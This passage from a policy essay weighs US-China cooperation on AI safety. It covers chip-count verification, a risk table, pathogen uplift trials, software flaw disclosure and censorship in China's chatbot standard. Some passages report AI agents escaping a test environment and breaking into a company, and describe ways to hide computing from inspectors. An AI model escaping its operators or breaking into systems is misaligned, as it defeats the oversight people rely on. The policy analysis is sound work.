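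How much a government's influence over its scientists matters depends on what the partners produce. If a Chinese team publishes a test with its code, an American team can run it and check the results, whatever the Chinese government wanted. In 1986 Yevgeny Velikhov was a senior figure in the Soviet scientific establishment, but his position did not affect what the American seismometers in Kazakhstan recorded. If the partners instead issue a joint judgement that a model is "safe enough", readers have to trust the scientists who made that judgement. Readers should be equally careful about judgements from scientists employed by the companies that sell the models.

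The association's closeness to the state also gives it useful access to policymakers. Xue Lan, one of its leading figures, advises China's State Council. Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced what Xi Jinping said about AI in 2025. An independent Chinese critic would be easier for foreigners to trust, but would probably have much less effect on Chinese policy.

### How joint research could do harm

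Governments already have rules for scientists who work with partners in rival countries. An academic may have to look into a partner's military links, consult sanctions lists, and check whether export controls cover equipment or software. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these rules give little guidance on particular technologies, so they set out four dangers that matter especially for AI safety.

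One objection to joint research is that safety research makes AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model less likely to give harmful answers but also better at following instructions. A government that fears more capable AI might not want such research even from its own scientists.

Joint work could also help the rival more than it helps one's own side. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks. The design made it practical to train much deeper models, and it spread around the world. American companies benefited, but ventures like this one also helped China's technology industry significantly. A country that is well ahead has more to lose from such exchanges.

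Joint safety research might expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. For example, to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to a power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak, and no government wants to tell a rival that.

Finally, a rival could use cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or running a forbidden project on shared computers.

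The first two dangers are easy to exaggerate when scientists would publish the work anyway. Once a method is in a public paper, engineers in Beijing and California can both use it, whoever wrote it. A joint project adds to the danger only if partners learn things from each other that the paper leaves out, such as failed attempts and practical tricks. These can be valuable, but sharing them gives away less than sharing the whole method.

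### Where the dangers are smaller

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for the four dangers. They judge that rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against trying any of the four.

Chinese and American researchers could develop a way to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model. The method would not improve the model, and it would show only whether the figure the company had already declared was true. Inspectors might still notice what security equipment a data centre uses. A dishonest partner might also build a flaw into the method that let it fake compliance later. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk. Some other verification methods, such as mathematical proofs about how a model behaves, are more sensitive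 because they can reveal properties that even the model's developer did not know about.

Protocols are written procedures, such as the common definition of an AI incident and the list of what to report about it that Washington and Beijing need for their incident channel. Drafting a protocol mostly means writing down what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal a secret or access the other's models. The Singapore contributors produced something similar in 2026, a report with ten principles for managing AI agents. They include giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure that people can interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes rules from places including the United States, China and the EU.

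The usual objection to shared protocols is that a powerful state can gain control of the body that writes them. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones, to stop countries from protecting their own firms. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations got the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to adopt standards that suited them, and that China could then impose these on foreign companies in its market. They regard such misuse as the exception, and note that governments and companies everywhere use standards to further their own interests. In AI, the danger is greatest when standards use broad terms such as "harmful content", which could spread one government's censorship rules to other countries.

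Computing infrastructure is harder to share safely. A shared cluster could run large safety experiments that universities cannot afford, but someone could also use it to train a model for cyberattacks, and either partner could tamper with it. Sharing the cluster would, however, give each side a better chance of noticing what the other was doing on it. Software for running tests is less sensitive because it can organise a test without containing any dangerous knowledge, as Britain's Inspect platform does.

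Evaluations carry more risk because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many problems, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. If American testers showed Chinese colleagues how to get the most out of a model in a hacking test, they would also be teaching them how to make a model better at hacking. Even without such techniques, a good test gives someone building a dangerous model a score to aim for.

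Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Such work may be technically safe, but American and Chinese officials would disagree about what counts as biased. A test of whether a model obeys an instruction to stop would avoid that dispute.

In the London statement, the scientists similarly asked the leading AI countries to share information about threats and to build "domestic capacity" to evaluate models for cyberattack and biological risks. They did not propose that American and Chinese officials test a frontier model together.

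Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers risks but does not measure benefits, which limits what a government can conclude from it. A harmless project that nobody uses is worth less than a somewhat risky one that prevents an epidemic. Evaluations might be worth the risk because they deal with the most dangerous capabilities.

Casper and Mindermann go further than the evidence when they write that sharing safety research often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They cite the Bucknall paper on the mutual interest in such research, but that paper describes at least some risk in all four areas. Mindermann, Bengio, Bucknall and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, worked on both documents, so the Bucknall paper is not independent support for the claim. They know the subject well but have a professional stake in cooperation.

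### What a chip count can prove

Of the four areas, verification would matter most to a treaty that limited the training of large models. Such training needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an approach in which inspectors would have to check all computing above a threshold beyond which someone could break the agreement. The threshold can be a total number of operations or a speed in operations per second.

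Imagine a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. They run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed on average. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, this site could reach the limit in 29 days. An inspector would know that the owner could break the rule and that the site needed closer attention. The inspector could also use the count to rule out a run of 10²⁷ operations over 90 days, because the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ in that time, even at full speed.

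The 40 per cent utilisation figure is the least reliable number in the calculation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the software. For the same chips and 90 days, 1 per cent gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit, and 90 per cent gives 7.0 × 10²⁶, seven times the limit. A chip's rating also depends on how precisely it stores each number, so a treaty would have to specify which rating counts.

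Even an exact total would not show what the chips were used for. The 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations could have gone to training one very large model, training hundreds of small ones, or answering questions from millions of customers. The total also would not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

A government could defeat the count by hiding chips. Suppose it declares the 100,000 chips honestly but keeps another 35,000 at a secret site. At the same speed, the hidden chips would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to break the limit. With only 10,000 hidden chips, breaking it would take about 290 days. To prevent this, inspectors would need to follow chips from the factory and check some shipments. They could also look for unexplained electricity use. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, 35,000 would need about 49 megawatts, which is difficult but not impossible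 to disguise as an ordinary factory's use.

More efficient training weakens the limit even if everyone obeys it. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a quarter of the computing, the run in the example would need only 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit. Governments could lower the limit each time this happened, but each reduction would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection. Eventually, inspections might have to cover consumer graphics cards, which *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out.

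Chip tracking also has a political problem. *How to Catch a GPU* lists export controls alongside tracking and inspections as technical ways to enforce an agreement, and deliberately sets aside questions of law, commerce and sovereignty that Chinese officials could not ignore. China would probably refuse to provide a full record of where every advanced chip was because, like a candid incident report, it would show Washington which Chinese companies had got around US export controls.

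### Checking what the chips did

The easiest thing to verify about chips is that they are idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that advanced chips need racks, cooling and networking, so an inspector who sees them stacked on a table can be confident that they are not training a model.

A data centre could keep a register of the jobs its working chips run, recording each job's size and whether it trained a model or served customers. The owner could easily cheat by listing a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations as ten jobs of 3.1 × 10²⁵, each well below the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that such a register gives no strong guarantee unless someone re-runs some of the work.

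To re-run part of a training job, inspectors need detailed records of it, including copies of the model saved along the way. They pick a stretch at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at its beginning using the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the saved copy at its end. Small rounding differences are normal, so the two sides would have to agree on how close a match must be. Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the training. If 2 per cent of the recorded stretches were false and inspectors checked 100 at random, they would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch.

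Re-running a declared job shows that it is real, but not that it was the only job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore also proposes compute accounting, which compares the chips' total use with the use that declared jobs explain. Sensors outside the chips could measure signs of activity, such as electricity use, and count the hours each chip worked. In the example, 100,000 chips working day and night for 90 days make 216 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs explained only 150 million, the owner would have to account for the other 66 million.

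A chip owner could hide a secret project by understating how fast its declared work ran. It could claim that a job had run at 10 per cent utilisation for 90 days when it had run at 40 per cent and finished in under 23, leaving 67 days for the secret project. Sensors that only showed whether a chip was active could not detect this. Inspectors who re-ran part of the job on the same type of chip would have a better chance, because they would see how quickly it could run. The two methods are therefore much stronger together than alone.

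Training records also expose much more than a chip count does, because they contain a company's data and methods. Inspectors might therefore have to re-run training on sealed machines that both governments had examined and that reported only whether the results matched. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a deal would be possible if the machines revealed nothing else. But each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips inside, and the most advanced chips are mostly American designs.

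Researchers could try these methods without a treaty or a frontier model. Chinese and American teams could rent a few hundred older chips, train a small public model on them, and take turns hiding a second computing job for the other team to find. As in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, they would be testing the instruments rather than each other's honesty. They would also learn which ways of hiding a job work before either government had to rely on the methods.

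## Which risks allow narrow cooperation

Chinese and American researchers could practise hiding computing jobs from each other whatever their governments thought about censorship. Whether the governments would ever use the resulting methods depends on the danger. Five questions help to sort the dangers that rivals can work on from those they can't:

- Do all sides lose if it happens? A government that expects to gain has little reason to prevent it.
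- Does the safeguard give away an advantage? A coded lock on a warhead does not, but a cap on training could cost the leading country its lead.
- Can the other parties check compliance?
- Must the parties agree on political values, such as what people may say?
- Which states have to take part?

The answers depend on what each government means by a risk, and its documents give some evidence of that.

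### Whether the documents describe the same dangers

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. It rates how similarly the two sides understand each risk, based on 430 passages read in the original languages. Agreement was strong on unreliable systems and on users' need for information about the systems they use. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and bias, and weak only on privacy.

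The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities covers a difference in how the US and China assess weapons risks. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests Chinese models, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. These views lead to different tests. A test for forbidden content would fail a model that quoted an old textbook, even if the quotation helped nobody. It might pass a model that corrected an amateur's laboratory mistakes, because each reply would look like ordinary advice.

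The comparison is dated because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many from an order that Donald Trump has since revoked. They also point out that areas of common ground are not necessarily where talks would do the most good.

Chinese regulators have since written more about extreme risks. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as guidance without legal force that covers nearly thirty risks. The framework's drafters warn that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge from models that look up documents as they answer. They advise developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical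 weapons out of training data, and suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

In the document, "loss of control" covers both the spread of weapons knowledge and AI that escapes its operators. An American negotiator who found the phrase in a Chinese draft would have to ask which danger it referred to.

China's framework has covered the risk of AI escaping human control since its first version. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, the 2024 version said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines for AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

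Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. It is therefore better evidence of what officials believe than speeches to foreigners. Much of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) comes from such speeches. In it, MIRI, an American research institute worried about human extinction, collected encouraging statements, such as a Chinese ambassador's wish in 2023 to keep "the ability to press the stop button".

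The November 2026 *Qiushi* essay was also written for domestic readers, and jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not call for a slowdown, but 青原 lists the escape of AI among the dangers that no country can handle alone. The essay attributes disagreements over other issues, namely autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, to differences in values.

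Both governments want human control of AI, but they may disagree about which humans should have it. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described the framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The difference hardly matters for an off switch, which both governments want to work, but if a treaty promised "human control" without naming a mechanism, Beijing could cite that promise to justify controlling what chatbots tell people.

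### Ten risks compared

The table lists risks roughly from most to least promising for narrow cooperation. Its ratings are judgements, and several depend on which safeguard the parties choose.

| Risk | Do all sides lose? | Does the safeguard give away an advantage? | Can others check? | Must they agree on political values? | Who has to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Yes | Hardly | No | No | US, Russia, China, then other nuclear states |
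| AI help to non-state groups seeking pathogens | Yes | Little, if test questions stay secret | Partly | No | US, China |
| Loss of control | Yes | Little for alerts and off switches, a lot for training limits | Partly | No | US, China |
| Synthetic media | From fraud, yes | Little for labels | Partly | Not for labels | US, China |
| Criminal cyberattacks | Mostly | Some | Partly | On what counts as a crime | US, China, Russia |
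| Theft of model weights | Only if criminals are the thieves | Some | Hardly | No | US, China |
| State cyberattacks | No | A lot | Hardly | No | US, China, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | A lot | Hardly | No | US, Russia, China, other military powers |
| Political speech | No | A lot, for a government that censors | Easily | Yes | Any state that hosts chatbots |
| Surveillance | No | A lot | Hardly | Yes | States that use or sell it |

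No government gains from a nuclear launch that nobody ordered. The United States and China promised in Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with humans. Neither can verify that the other is keeping the promise, because an inspector would have to study the software of a nuclear command system, which no government would allow.

Poor checking does less harm when a government gains nothing by cheating on a partner that keeps the pact. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government gets 5 points for such cheating and 3 for keeping the pact. If it got only 2 for cheating, it would do better to keep the pact, even in a single round. It would still cheat if it expected its partner to cheat, since it would then get 1 point instead of 0. Similarly, a general who believed that a rival had automated its nuclear launches might want to do the same to keep up. Reassurance is therefore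 more useful here than inspection. This favourable rating covers only the launch decision, and the United States and Russia both voted against the UN resolution on human control of whole nuclear command systems.

Recent incidents have given both the United States and China reason to worry about loss of control. In July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into the American company Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times. Sending an alert through the planned incident channel would require little sacrifice from either government, and far less than limiting training. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements unworkable for now, because China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes and Washington prefers to shield its industry from regulation. The concern about access applies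 less to counting chips, which reveals no weights, though China would probably resist a full count too.

Cooperation on labelling synthetic media looks easier. Siddiqui and colleagues found significant overlap on labelling AI-generated content, and recommend that an industry coalition on the origins of digital media either admit Chinese companies or open a separate dialogue with them. A label can record which software made a video without any agreement about whether the video is true. 青原 complains of forged recordings of politicians and doctored historical footage in 2026. Governments could agree to label both, but banning falsified history would require them to agree on what happened.

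A chatbot's political speech is easy to check, since anyone with access can ask it about Tiananmen. But the American and Chinese governments want different answers, so inspection would only confirm that they disagree.

The United States and China are also divided over the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Siddiqui and colleagues found documents from both countries that call for protecting weights. But many leading Chinese models are free to download, so theft worries Washington more, and it worries most about theft by China. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint security standards, with ways for outsiders to confirm that protection is adequate without seeing the weights. Countries already share encryption standards on similar terms. However, security measures that keep criminals out of a Chinese data centre would also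 keep out American spies, so each government would make its own spying harder by helping the other improve its security.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons deadlocked mainly over military advantage, which does not fit 青原's explanation that societies draw ethical lines differently. Surveillance is much closer to a dispute about values, because a government that tracks its critics sees the technology as a benefit. Even members of the Council of Europe kept an exemption for national security.

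### Where China is needed and where Russia is

China has to take part in any cooperation on dangers from frontier models. If only American companies tested whether their models give help with pathogens, an amateur could download a Chinese model instead. Russia has no laboratory near the frontier, so a testing pact without Russia would leave a much smaller gap than one without China. Russians could still download and alter someone else's model, but the model's developer is better placed to prevent that than the Russian government is.

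Russia matters more for nuclear weapons, because a promise about launches that excluded it would not cover one of the two largest arsenals. It can also block agreement wherever decisions require consensus, as it did over autonomous weapons.

The United States and China can agree on model testing without giving Russia a veto. Russia might resent being excluded and become less helpful on nuclear risks, but the three-way nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be a better place to address that than a meeting about testing models Russia doesn't build.

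Nearly everything in the table requires US participation, and US refusals matter as much as Russian ones. A testing pact without the United States would leave out most of the strongest models.

### Pathogens: sharing the duty but not the questions

The US and Chinese governments both want to prevent frontier models from helping non-state groups make biological weapons. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* calls biosecurity a potential early subject for engagement, with a "small but genuine possibility" of progress. Specialists from Tsinghua and Brookings discussed misuse of AI by such groups in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026).

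If Washington and Beijing each required companies to test frontier models for this danger before release, they would need a common measure of how much a model helps. They could get one without handling anything dangerous by having untrained volunteers attempt a laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half would have only the internet, and half would also have the model.

Imagine that 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with the internet and 30 of 100 with the model. The model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but a trial of this size has a wide margin of error:

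1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.107, or about 11 points.

The true effect could therefore plausibly be between 9 and 31 points. If the governments had set the danger threshold at 10, a company could argue that the trial had not shown a breach. With 400 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 15 and 25 points, which is clearly above the threshold. Because a company could otherwise pass by running a small trial, a pact would have to set the size of the trial and who bears the burden of proof, as well as the threshold.

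The governments could publish all of that. Each would keep its questions about real pathogens secret, because they could help a weapons programme. It would also keep secret the correct answers and the tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The governments would tell each other only whether a model had crossed the threshold and what kind of safeguard the developer then added.

Users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals of dangerous requests, but if the developer left the dangerous material out of the training data, users have to find it and train the model on it. The Chinese framework's advice to filter training data is therefore more useful for Chinese models than another rule about refusals. Filtering does not stop a model from looking up the missing documents as it answers. Nor would it stop an amateur from ordering DNA, which is why the scientists who met in London in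 April 2026 wanted compulsory screening of orders.

American and Chinese testers could check that their trials were comparable by running the harmless task on the same older public model. Checking the secret tests would be harder for China than for the United States. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it in private, but Chinese officials who tested a closed American model through the company's service would reveal their questions to the company. To prevent this, Washington might have to offer access on a sealed computer that recorded nothing, and the company would have to trust that the Chinese officials could not copy the model.

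A pact to filter biological weapons knowledge out of AI models would cover models that companies release to the public, but a government could still keep an unfiltered model in a military laboratory. Filtered public models would not prove that a state has no weapons programme. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency, while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention.

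### Cyberattacks: the same flaw serves thieves and spies

Governments would find it harder to separate criminals from their own intelligence services in cyberspace. Attackers usually need a flaw in software, which the software's maker can fix for everyone if whoever finds it reports it. A spy agency that keeps the flaw secret can use it, but so can any criminal who finds it.

The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Windows with a tool called EternalBlue. Unknown hackers published the tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in about 150 countries, including China, and disrupted British hospitals. The US government blamed North Korea for the attack. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many owners had not installed it.

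A simple calculation shows how AI could change the choice. Suppose that a secret flaw is worth 10 to a government's spies, and that a criminal attack through the same flaw would cost the country 50. If p is the chance that criminals find it too, secrecy pays as long as

10 > 50p, or p < 0.2.

When p is 0.05, the expected loss is 2.5 and the government keeps the flaw. If cheap AI tools raise p to 0.5, the expected loss is 25, and even a selfish government does better by having the flaw repaired. This gives some reason for optimism, but the government may still keep the flaw if a spy agency counts its own gains and ignores the hospital's losses, or if the government expects its rival to suffer more from the same attack.

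A shared list of unrepaired software flaws would bypass the incompatible disclosure rules that 青原 complains about, but it would also give both countries' hackers a list of targets. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that state hackers benefit. The United States has its own process for deciding which flaws to disclose, and it keeps some secret. The two governments could more safely agree that anyone who finds a flaw in widely used open-source software first tells its maintainers. The governments would exchange details only after a repair was available.

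Chinese and American officials also describe each other's models as threats. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten Chinese infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Two months later Scott Bessent called Chinese models used by attackers "dangerous". Yet when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A ban on models that can analyse attacks would have hindered that investigation.

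Earlier deals show how narrow an agreement may have to be. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of companies, but the promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Security firms saw fewer such thefts for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that locked companies' data for ransom, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended. Whether or not Russia has a frontier AI model, its help is needed against cybercrime because gangs operate from its territory.

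Police cooperation again raises the problem of opposed values. Russia first proposed the cybercrime convention that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The convention lets governments request electronic evidence from each other about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes criticism that severely may therefore be able to request evidence against its critics. Other governments can refuse, but they would receive fewer such requests under an agreement limited to attacks on hospitals, power and water.

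### Whether technical safety is neutral

Jia and Wang (2026) call technical safety standards "the lowest common denominator among states" in *Governing AI before it governs us*. China's standard for public AI services, which took effect in November 2025, is a good test of this claim. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

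Much of the standard would be unremarkable in any country. Companies must look for backdoors in their models, separate training systems from those that serve customers, and let users keep their input out of training. But an appendix lists 31 safety risks, starting with content that violates "socialist core values". This category includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. The list does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

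The testing rules follow the list. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more on each of the eight kinds of content in the "core values" group, but none has to be about pathogens. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it weekly, and be ready to suspend users who keep entering illegal or "unhealthy" information. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

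The testing method works equally well with a different list of topics, so a company that replaced subversion with nerve agents would have a recognisable Western safety test. A joint project that made refusals harder to bypass could help a Chinese company to block questions about Tiananmen as well as about pathogens. The organisations involved also overlap. China's computer emergency response centre co-published Framework 2.0 and helped to draft the chatbot standard. DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the police ministry also helped to draft the standard.

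Supporters of cooperation can reply that a narrow remit keeps censorship out, and they are right about several of the safeguards discussed above. A threshold for help with pathogens requires no view about socialism, an incident alert can leave out what anyone wrote, and a test of whether an agent stops when told to needs no list of banned subjects. The parties can also specify that a label for synthetic media records the software and never the person. This precaution is necessary because Siddiqui and colleagues found Chinese proposals to make AI content traceable to users. China also built its keyword system without Western help, so a joint paper that repeats public methods adds little to it.

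Limiting experiments to pathogens does not keep cooperation narrow when the joint research produces a better general-purpose filter, because the inventors cannot stop a censor from training the same filter on political questions.

Narrow cooperation also fails for monitoring users. Someone seeking a weapon may spread harmless-looking questions over many conversations, so a company has to keep and search those conversations to detect the pattern. Its government can order it to search the same records for critics, and American agencies could make their own demands. A shared watch list would be worse, because the governments disagree about who is dangerous. In Xinjiang, for example, Chinese authorities have treated veils and certain beards as signs of extremism. Western governments could tell Beijing how a group got past a model's safeguards without naming the users. But then a dangerous person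 whom one country has caught and banned could open an account in the other.
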